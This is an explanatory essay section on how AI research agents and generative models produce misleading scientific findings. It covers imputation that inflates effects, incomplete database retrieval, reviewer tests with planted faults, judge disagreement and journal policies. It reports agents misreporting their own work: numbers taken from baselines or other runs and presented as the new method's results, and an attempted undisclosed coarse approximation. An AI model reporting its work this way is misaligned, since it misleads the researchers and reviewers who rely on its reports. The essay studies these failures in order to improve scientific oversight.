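*Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, August 2026) reports a warning about a different danger. The warning comes from an opinion article in the journal *Patterns* by Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University. Burger considers ten possible uses of generative AI in studies that measure large numbers of genes, proteins or other molecules at once.

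He separates uses where the model's output is an idea from uses where the output becomes evidence. If a model wrongly recommends a drug candidate, the laboratory test fails and the researchers lose time and money. The search for ART was of the first kind, because the agents proposed something that scientists could then look for in infected bacteria. If a model fills in missing measurements or invents a comparison group, its mistakes become part of the data used to test the idea.

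Suppose a protein averages 100 units in both patients and healthy people, but 40% of the readings are missing in each group. A model fills the gaps. It has learned from earlier papers that patients with this disease tend to have high levels, so it supplies 110 for the patients and 100 for the healthy people. The patients' average becomes 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 110 = 104, and the study appears to confirm the earlier papers.

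Generated data can also make a chance difference look like a firm result. With 20 patients and 20 healthy people, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups is less than one standard error, which is very weak evidence of a real difference. A generator trained on these 40 people will reproduce the difference. If a researcher uses it to generate 1,000 artificial people for each group and analyses them as if they were real, the same difference is 6.7 standard errors, although nobody has measured anyone new.

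Burger told Öz that a model somewhere in a long chain of processing would more often strengthen or distort a real signal than produce an obvious invention, and that researchers would have trouble noticing the change. He is describing a risk, and his article does not count false discoveries that have already happened. A model can also blur the data so much that researchers miss a real effect.

An agent's data can be badly wrong even when it invents nothing, as a test with virus sequences shows. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues gave agents 120 requests for records from a public database, and had checked the right answer to each by hand. One request, for Ebola sequences collected in Africa in the first half of 2014, should have returned 266 records. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, received the same prompt three times and returned 106, 15 and 5 records.

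The researchers then used each set to estimate when the viruses in the outbreak had last shared a common ancestor. The hand-checked records gave January 2014, in line with earlier studies. One of the incomplete sets gave 1922, which any virologist would question. The set of 106 was more dangerous because its estimate, April 2014, looks plausible even though the set had no sequences from Guinea. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3% across the systems tested, and newer models did better. It rose above 90% for every system once the agents could call a conventional program that retrieves the records in a fixed way.

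### Why the cases don't add up to an error rate

In the cases that went wrong, someone found the problem by making a comparison that the original analysis had left out. Nusrat and Nusrat compared the results with those from random genes, Gihawi and colleagues checked the counts from before normalisation, and Suchak and colleagues looked at other papers from the same survey. For the Ebola sequences, the comparison was with records that people had assembled by hand.

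The results can't simply be combined, because the re-tests counted different things: hypotheses about genes, sentences in a report and published associations. One hypothesis out of three held up for Kosmos, and 13 associations out of 28 held up for depression. A person may have done all the work in some of the NHANES papers, and people certainly chose the normalisation in the cancer study. Some re-tests were also more demanding than others. CDO1 counts as a success after a check on the original data, while ART went through a new experiment.

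The choice of which findings to re-test would distort the failure rate even if everyone counted failures the same way. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 findings are wrong, and outsiders re-test 30% of the wrong ones, because they look odd, but only 5% of the right ones. They would re-test 30 wrong findings and 45 right ones, so 40% of the re-tests would fail, four times the true rate of 10%. Re-tests can also understate the true rate, since outsiders may never re-test an artifact that looks convincing.

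The makers of these systems also choose which results to test and present. Mitchener and colleagues selected the three reports for their accuracy test and the seven discoveries they presented, and Anthropic built its announcement around one of the 20 systems that its agents had written up. Estimating how often such findings are wrong would require a random sample of everything the systems reported, including the findings that nobody thought worth announcing.

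## Can reviewers catch an artifact from the paper, the code or the logs?

Journal reviewers usually see the finished paper and sometimes the code, but not the failed runs or the earlier versions of the analysis. An AI research system can save all of this in a trace log, a full record of what it ran and the results. Luo and colleagues tested how much that record helps.

For each of their four faults they assembled 200 projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist, half with the fault and half without. Some faults were rare, so they planted examples by hand. To create leakage, for instance, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked for the fault, first with only the paper and then with the paper, logs and code:

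| Fault | Found, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. A stronger model would probably do better with the logs, but it would still struggle with the paper alone, because if a system ran five analyses and the paper mentions only one, a reviewer can't find the other four in the paper.

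The 74% comes from a set in which half the projects were faulty. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 submissions have a fault. At the average rates in the experiment, the model would flag 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be right. If the model saw only the paper, about 10% would be right, no better than picking submissions at random. The model's instructions also described the fault to look for, an advantage that a reviewer lacks. No human reviewers took part, so we don't know how they would have compared.

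Luo and colleagues propose that journals and conferences require the logs and code with every AI-generated paper, and audit them. Their results support the requirement better than the audit, at least if this model does the auditing. A dishonest author could also edit the logs to hide a fault, as Luo and colleagues did to plant one. Logs are better evidence when they come from software that neither the agent nor the author controls.

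### Real numbers in the wrong place

A reviewer with access to the files might search them for each number in the paper. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that this hardly works. They examined submissions from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of 15 open research problems, and labelled 256 numbers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and the other 211 were reported results. The agents' files supported 158 of the results but not the other 53.

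Of those 53 numbers, 47 appeared in the files, but for another experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated the share at about four in five after correcting for how they drew the sample. One paper gave 0.9992 as the fidelity of the agent's new method, but the figure came from the baseline. Another gave an error of 0.045 that was the standard deviation from a different run. A third reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many of a certain operation, but the only match in the files was a line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds.

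Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents typically misattribute numbers rather than invent them. The 1.57 seconds is a reason for some caution, because result files hold so many numbers that an invented one will often match something. If the files contain 5,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a made-up figure with three decimals has a 99% chance of appearing among them. To measure this on real files, they added seven to the last decimal place of 1,351 numbers from the papers, and found 88% of the altered values in the files. At that rate, if the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have appeared in the files anyway.

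The altered values were close to real results, so they may have matched more easily than purely invented values would. When a baseline's score appears in place of the new method's, a mix-up also seems much more likely than a coincidence. Misattribution is clearly common, but we can't tell how common from the count of 47.

### Matching the words as well as the number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to establish which result a number came from. It uses no language model and works like this:

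1. It takes each number from the paper along with the words around it. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
2. It searches the result files for values that round to that number. The agent's own prose and code don't count as evidence.
3. It scores each match by how many words the paper and the file entry share. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(u × c), where u is the number of different words in the two together and c is the number in the paper's context.
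4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different values. For 0.4583 they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

Suppose the paper's context has nine words and the file entry has seven. If they share four, there are 12 different words in total, and the score is 4/√(12 × 9) = 0.38. If they share only one, the score is 1/√(15 × 9) = 0.09, which is too low.

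One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain. The program certified this number because the files had an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

The program certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were right. A search for the number alone accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones. Nearly all of the improvement on the labelled numbers came from matching the words. The decoys made no difference on those numbers, but they cut the share of altered values that the program accepted from 19% to 1.3%, so they protect mainly against invented numbers.

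The program certifies only about a quarter of the results in the papers. Most of the numbers it did not certify were traceable after all (57% in one sample and 72% in the other), so a lack of certification is weak evidence of a problem, and a journal that treated it as proof of an error would usually accuse authors wrongly.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence the human labellers saw. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. A sensible approach is to have the program certify the numbers it can, a language model sort the rest, and people check the doubtful cases. It would be better still for software to insert each number into the paper directly from a named entry in the results, which would give the agent fewer chances to copy the wrong one.

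### Two judges and two pass rates

A language model, GPT-6-Astra, decided which submissions to *Into the Unknown* passed the integrity condition. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them with the same instructions and criteria. GPT-6-Astra had passed six of the 30, and Claude passed 12. Their grades matched on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6-Astra passed one.

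The second judge passed 12 of the 30 submissions: five of the six that the first judge had passed and seven of the 24 that it had failed. The sample deliberately included extra passes, so the two groups have to be scaled up separately. If those proportions held for the whole benchmark, the second judge would have passed about 50 of the 135, compared with the published figure of 21. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it shows how much a pass rate can depend on the judge.

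A slightly more lenient judge can produce a much higher pass rate when a submission has to meet every criterion. Each submission had about 18 integrity criteria. If a judge passes each one 95% of the time, 40% of submissions meet all 18. At 98%, 70% do.

Each judge nearly always repeated its verdicts, so running one judge several times wouldn't have revealed the difference between the two. Both ranked the agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-weight developers in the same order, which suggests that rankings may be more reliable than pass rates. The second judge was most lenient towards agents built on models from its own maker, Anthropic, though this could be due to chance. No human settled the disagreements, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate.

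A paper that reports a pass rate needs to give the judge's name and version. Pass rates from different judges aren't comparable, so an improvement from one year to the next could come from a change of judge.

At Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 for research done mostly by AI, AI agents wrote the first round of reviews and people assessed only the top submissions, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025). The conference accepted 48 of 314 papers. Under this system, a person may still catch an artifact that an AI reviewer rated highly, but no person will assess a sound paper that the AI reviewer rated too low.

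### A false finding with perfect records

Even a complete record shows only that a number came from a particular run. The data behind the run can still be misleading. For example, researchers search FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected side effects, for drugs and conditions that appear together unusually often. Doctors, patients and others voluntarily sent in its 31.8 million reports. One paper linked the drug sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. But doctors prescribe sildenafil to treat that condition, as the pharmacologist Charles Khouri pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025).

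Invented counts show how such a result can arise. Suppose 1,000 reports concern the drug and 100 of them mention the condition, while only 1,000 of a million reports on other drugs mention it. The odds are 100 to 900 for the drug and 1,000 to 999,000 for the others, so the odds ratio is 111. A reviewer could trace each count to the file, find the code correct and the log complete, and get about the same ratio from a random half of the reports. The association exists in the data, but it comes from which patients take the drug rather than from the drug's effects.

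For this kind of artifact, knowing the subject helps a reviewer more than having the logs. A lung specialist could reject the claim after reading the title, but an auditor who compared the paper with the logs would find nothing wrong.

The same method can also point to a real risk. One such analysis found that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might increase the risk of bladder cancer. Further studies supported the link, and the drug's label changed. The logs of a good analysis and a bad one could therefore look almost identical.

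A trace log usually starts when the agent loads the file, and by then many artifacts are already in the data. For example, the number of FAERS reports about a drug depends partly on how new the drug is and how much media attention it gets, but the file may have no column for either. A useful record would therefore also describe who collected the data, what they left out and how the rules changed.

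### Where experts should spend their time

The submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could check contained about 147 numbers each. The AI judge had only two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers, so it mostly looked at the headline results. It rated Claude-Opus-5.5 about as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol, but the program certified 14% of Claude-Opus-5.5's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Claude-Opus-5.5 gets its headline numbers right and is less careful with the rest. However, when they read the numbers that the program did not certify, they found that some were traceable.

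Random spot checks would help reviewers catch errors. If one number in five is wrong, a reviewer who picks ten at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If only one in 50 is wrong, the chance drops to 18%, but the paper also has far fewer errors. Random checks also give a fair estimate of the error rate, and neither the agent nor the author can prepare for them.

Looking for artifacts takes longer and needs someone who knows the data, so it makes sense to start with surprising claims, which are more likely to be false even after passing a test. It also makes sense to prioritize claims that would do harm if they were false. Khouri notes that patients can stop taking a drug after a published safety warning, so a false warning deserves more of an expert's time than a harmless error about an obscure algorithm.

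In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) built charts to help people choose what to read and tried them on 103 papers by FARS, the system that produces a paper roughly every two hours. The charts show recurring weaknesses, as well as each paper's topic, its novelty compared with the other papers and its score from an automated reviewer. About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, which counts as acceptable. Pal and Mueller suggest concentrating on borderline papers and highly novel ones.

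Novelty seems a better guide than a borderline review score for finding artifacts. A borderline score suggests that a paper might be weak, but an artifact can make a paper look strong, with a large effect and a clean plot. An automated reviewer that sees only the paper can therefore give it a high score.

Experts can also step in before there is a paper. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that review at the end is inadequate and that auditing logs and code during the research can expose problems earlier. In seven of the 19 systems they compare, people mainly judge the finished output. In one example they describe, an expert using GPT-5 to model how thermonuclear burning spreads recognised when the output was still noise, and refused to let the model replace a full calculation with an undisclosed coarse approximation. A reviewer who saw only the final curves could easily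 have missed either problem.

Agents are poor at asking for such help. In a small test on ten research tasks, Emami and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5-mini a way to ask the user questions and encouraged it to do so. It asked one question. When they forced it to ask before every action, it asked 92, and its score fell to 0.24, from 0.39 without any questions. Every answer it got was an automatic message telling it to continue, so the test shows that constant interruption does harm, but not how much the agent would gain from good advice.

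Pausing the agent for expert review at a few fixed points may work better than either extreme. One pause could come just after the agent loads the data, so the expert can open the file and ask where the rows came from. Another could come just before the agent picks which result to report, while the expert can still see the results it will leave out.

### What journals and conferences ask for

Most of the new rules concern disclosure. The *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, requires every paper to include a section on AI use. Authors must say whether a language model proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, cleaned the data or interpreted the results. They must also disclose that a model implemented a method, but ICLR only recommends disclosing that a model wrote code, and the two are hard to tell apart. ICLR can reject a paper without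 review if it contains a substantial falsehood from a model. ICLR doesn't ask for logs, so a reviewer may learn that a model cleaned the data without finding out which rows it removed.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, says that scientists who use these agents should disclose it, and should also supervise the agents carefully and answer questions about the work afterwards. That would be difficult for someone who hasn't looked at the data.

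Other venues refuse AI-written text. NeurIPS (2026) requires people to write substantially all of the text in its position paper track and allows AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Several Chinese journals reject even papers that AI has polished, according to an October news report, *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* (钟, 2026). One, a journal on Mount Wutai, had received manuscripts with altered quotations, invented references and made-up historical facts. Another admits that it can't reliably detect AI text.

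Rules about wording can keep out invented references, but they don't stop a person from writing up an artifact that an agent found. The same news report mentions journals that allow AI for organising and analysing data, which they class as outside the core of the research. But these are among the tasks where using AI without supervision carries the most risk of artifacts.

Conferences and journals also differ on whether reviewers may use AI. BJPS (2026), the policy of a leading philosophy of science journal, forbids referees to share a manuscript with an AI system or use one to formulate a report. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* sets out two policies, and authors may require the first or accept either. Under both, the reviewer is responsible for the whole review. CAISc 2026 invites AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Under a rule like that of BJPS, reviewers could not have an AI system audit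 the logs, so a person would have to read them.

Journals apply their strictest rules to studies of public health datasets, after a surge of formulaic papers based on the NHANES survey and similar sources. Studies using FAERS, the FDA's adverse event database, rose from about 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024. In 2024 they made up nearly 60% of the papers in *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, which now considers them only by invitation. PLOS now checks whether such submissions have a legitimate research question and how old the dataset is. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, by Rudan, Song and colleagues, requires authors to state how many papers they have published from such datasets in three years, whether they used AI and how they ruled out false positives, as Nature reported.

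Since May 2025, the publisher Frontiers has required independent external validation for every study of a health dataset. Its pharmacology journal has rejected 739 FAERS submissions since July 2024 and has published nine since it updated its guidelines in 2025. External validation catches an artifact only if the second source doesn't share the artifact's cause. For example, a European database of side effects would probably also link sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension, because European doctors prescribe it for that condition too.

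### The cost of checking

An obvious objection to these checks is that they take too much time. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* was rejecting more than 80% of the FAERS studies it received, and its publisher says the workload was hard to manage even after adding resources. In NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, the researcher Rumi Chunara says checklists like the *Journal of Global Health*'s "take a lot of time", though she thinks they lead to good work.

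Logs give reviewers more to check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program failed to check 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the files were too large or the search ran too long. Those were the biggest projects, where a reader would also have the most trouble finding an error by hand. Logs of medical research may also contain patients' records, which a journal can't simply publish.

The objection is convincing against reading every log in full but weaker against requiring authors to keep one, because software can write the log during the run and the journal can ask for it later. A journal could run the automatic checks on everything, then give its experts a small random sample along with the claims that would matter most if they were wrong. Blanket bans require the least work from reviewers, but they also exclude analyses like the one that pointed to the risk from pioglitazone.
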